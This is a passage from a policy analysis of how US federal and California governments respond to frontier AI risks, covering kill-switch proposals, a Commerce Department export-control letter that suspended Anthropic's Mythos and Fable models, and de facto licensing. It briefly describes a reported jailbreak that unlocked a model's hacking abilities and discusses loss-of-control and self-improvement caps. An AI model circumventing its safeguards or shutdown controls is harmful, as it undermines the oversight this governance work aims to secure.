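The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that there might not be time to pass the changes. It also came after OpenAI's own accident, and 18 days after the chief executive of Hugging Face, the company attacked in that accident, had called for companies to be forced to disclose such attacks. If a government waits for developers to point out gaps in a law, it will mostly hear about gaps that are already public or that developers want closed.

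### California's plan to set its own standards

In September, Governor Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to work out new safety rules, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which included a similar requirement. The order also sped up work on the state's two new laws about AI verifiers and auditors.

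The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of regulatory markets. The recommendations would replace much of SB 53's trust in companies with outside control. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified plans for containing their models. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down immediately.

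The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The Institute for Progress reports that in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international agreements.

California would need far more expertise for these powers than it needs for SB 53. To cap self-improvement, officials would have to measure it. METR needed Anthropic's private data even to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's research. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) commented on a proposal that also relied on severe-risk tests and outside audits. The paper found that neither metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control nor a system of certified assessors yet existed,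 and projected that building them would take years.

An emergency shutdown needs less measurement but much faster judgement. An official might have a few hours to decide whether to switch off a model that hospitals and banks were using, and would rely mainly on the developer for information.

The recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

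### A danger that none of the tools could stop

California could take months to respond because the break-in at Hugging Face did little damage. In June, the federal government had faced a risk that it thought needed an immediate response.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was strikingly good at hacking computer systems, and had given it only to selected users. In June it released Mythos 5 to a restricted group and Fable 5 to the public. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, with more safeguards against misuse.

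None of the five low-expertise tools gave officials a way to stop the release. Nobody had been hurt, so there was no incident to report and no grounds for a lawsuit. The transparency laws require a developer to describe a danger, but they don't let a state block the model. Federal agencies could refuse to buy Fable, but that would not stop anyone else from using it.

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order gave agencies 60 days to design this process and a set of classified tests of hacking ability, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The process was voluntary, and the order did not define which models it covered. The process did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable.

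On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

### Is using a model an export?

The department relied on export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods and technical knowledge abroad. To control something new, it usually publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. It can skip that step by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used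 export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. Yet the order applied to foreign nationals from every country, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

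A harder question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable's users send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sees only the answers hasn't received the technology. The department itself had classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

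The department could reply that a foreign company might use the answers to distil its own copy of the model. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that an engineer can laboriously work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the export rules for foreigners inside the country still exempt that version.

Rozenshtein finds the government's position plausible in parts. Weights are clearly technology, and answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon perhaps are too. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. The Trump administration had also made its own case harder in 2025, when it withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items.

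The order had side effects that a law written for AI could have avoided. Rozenshtein points out that the order could bar some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

### Who said the model was dangerous?

The government's main concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one. News reports identified the partner as Amazon. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration acted only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

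Anthropic described the same finding very differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall it.

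The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether Fable gave an attacker anything that other models did not. Specialists could have tested this by running the same tasks on several models, but the government published no such comparison with its order.

In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, where the advice had come from. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which help review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the letter because the rules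 did not require them to.

The federal government, unlike California's emergency office, had its own specialists, but outsiders can't tell how far the decision followed the specialists' advice and how far it followed Amazon's. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, and also develops its own AI models. Amazon's warning may have been entirely right, but an official who couldn't check it would have been relying on a company with several interests in the outcome.

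Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary form of licensing imposed after release. The government could have addressed this suspicion by publishing its evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* recommended public guidance on the threat and on what a company must do about it. It warned that without broader safety rules for AI, the department might be able to issue only one-off private orders.

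The ban lasted less than three weeks. In late June, the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to show future models to the government before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

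### A licence in all but name

On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that officials had asked for this and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

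The request to OpenAI weakens the theory that the government was only punishing Anthropic, and it led several writers to conclude that the United States now licenses AI models. Conner (2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, and sets out the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now decides what standard a new model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. No single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps have the same effect because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

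Kessler's testimony supports this. When a member of Congress asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion as Conner in June, so the view isn't limited to the administration's usual opponents.

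The administration can point out that the executive order expressly rules out any mandatory licence. A second article at Just Security argues that an order could not have created one anyway, because courts would quickly block a permit requirement with no basis in statute. A developer could therefore refuse to cooperate and sue, but most will probably cooperate, because a lawsuit takes months and a frontier model may be the best on the market for only a few.

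Conner is right about the effect, at least for the two companies involved. But the arrangement lacks the safeguards that usually make licensing tolerable, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but has kept it secret. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to favour a company or a political ally.

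The government could publish part of its review process without revealing its classified tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether the government will review their model. Export rules for chips already set similar public limits on measures such as processor speed. A compute threshold could be the first filter.

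Congress could also write a proper shutdown power into law. In July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the bill to the Hugging Face break-in. Conner wants any such power to be temporary, with the government required to disclose its use and courts able to review it. The EU already has a statutory power to restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

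### How soon would each tool reveal a new risk?

A government can respond to a new risk only after learning about it, and it learns months or years sooner through some of these tools than through others.

| Tool | Earliest sign of a new risk | Why the sign may be late or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Before training starts | It shows that a model is large, not what it can do |
| Federal pre-release access | Up to 30 days before release | Officials may test for the wrong abilities, or the model may stay inside the company |
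| Transparency report | At release, or every few months for internal models | The developer may not have looked for the risk |
| Procurement condition | When a company bids, or during the contract | The buyer may test only what it needs for one job |
| Incident report | Up to 15 days after the developer recognizes an incident | The event may fall outside the definition |
| Liability | After someone has suffered harm and sued | Victims may not know which model was responsible |

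Regulators learn the least about a model's dangers from the information they can get earliest. Officials can receive a compute figure before the model exists, but the figure would be the same for a model that is good at hacking and one that is good at poetry. A lawsuit can show in detail what went wrong, but only after the harm has happened.

With Mythos, the earliest useful sign was Anthropic's own announcement in April, rather than any of these. It came two months before the Commerce Department's letter. Under the state laws, a developer could have told the public nothing until the day of release.

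### Do simple rules buy time?

Defenders of laws like SB 53 see them as a first step. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the law should not be "the final chapter", and that the evidence it generates can be used to write better rules later. California's record partly supports this view. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and by November the state had a detailed plan for stricter rules, which is fast for a government. But little of the evidence came from the reports that SB 53 requires.

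Evidence is also of little use if the danger arrives before the legislature can act on it. California had time to act after the Hugging Face break-in, but with Mythos, Congress had only the two months between Anthropic's announcement and the release of Fable, and it passed no law on the subject.

The less hopeful reading is that simple rules leave governments to improvise with whatever powers they have. The June letter is strong evidence for this, since officials used an export law to deal with a jailbreak. They had known about Mythos since April and had a testing body to advise them, so a lack of information did not force them to use that law. But they had no legal power between asking Anthropic to withdraw the model and ordering it to shut out every foreigner in the world, and more experts would not have given them one.

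The episode is therefore stronger evidence against having only simple tools than against the tools themselves. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants "well-defined government response capabilities" in place before the next major incident. A legislature can define these without knowing what the next danger will be. For example, it could let an official suspend a model for 14 days, require the official to publish reasons, and end the suspension automatically unless an independent evaluator confirmed the danger. Experts would still have to judge the model, but the legislature would already have decided who they would be and set their deadline.

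Waiting does the most harm when a government can't undo the result. *The Closing Window* sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how easily they could recover. It rates a failure to enforce the rules as reversible, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training such a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running a copy takes only a few.

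The Commerce Department could get Fable taken offline within hours because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy from using it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at particular chokepoints. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a power to suspend the model is useful only before the release.
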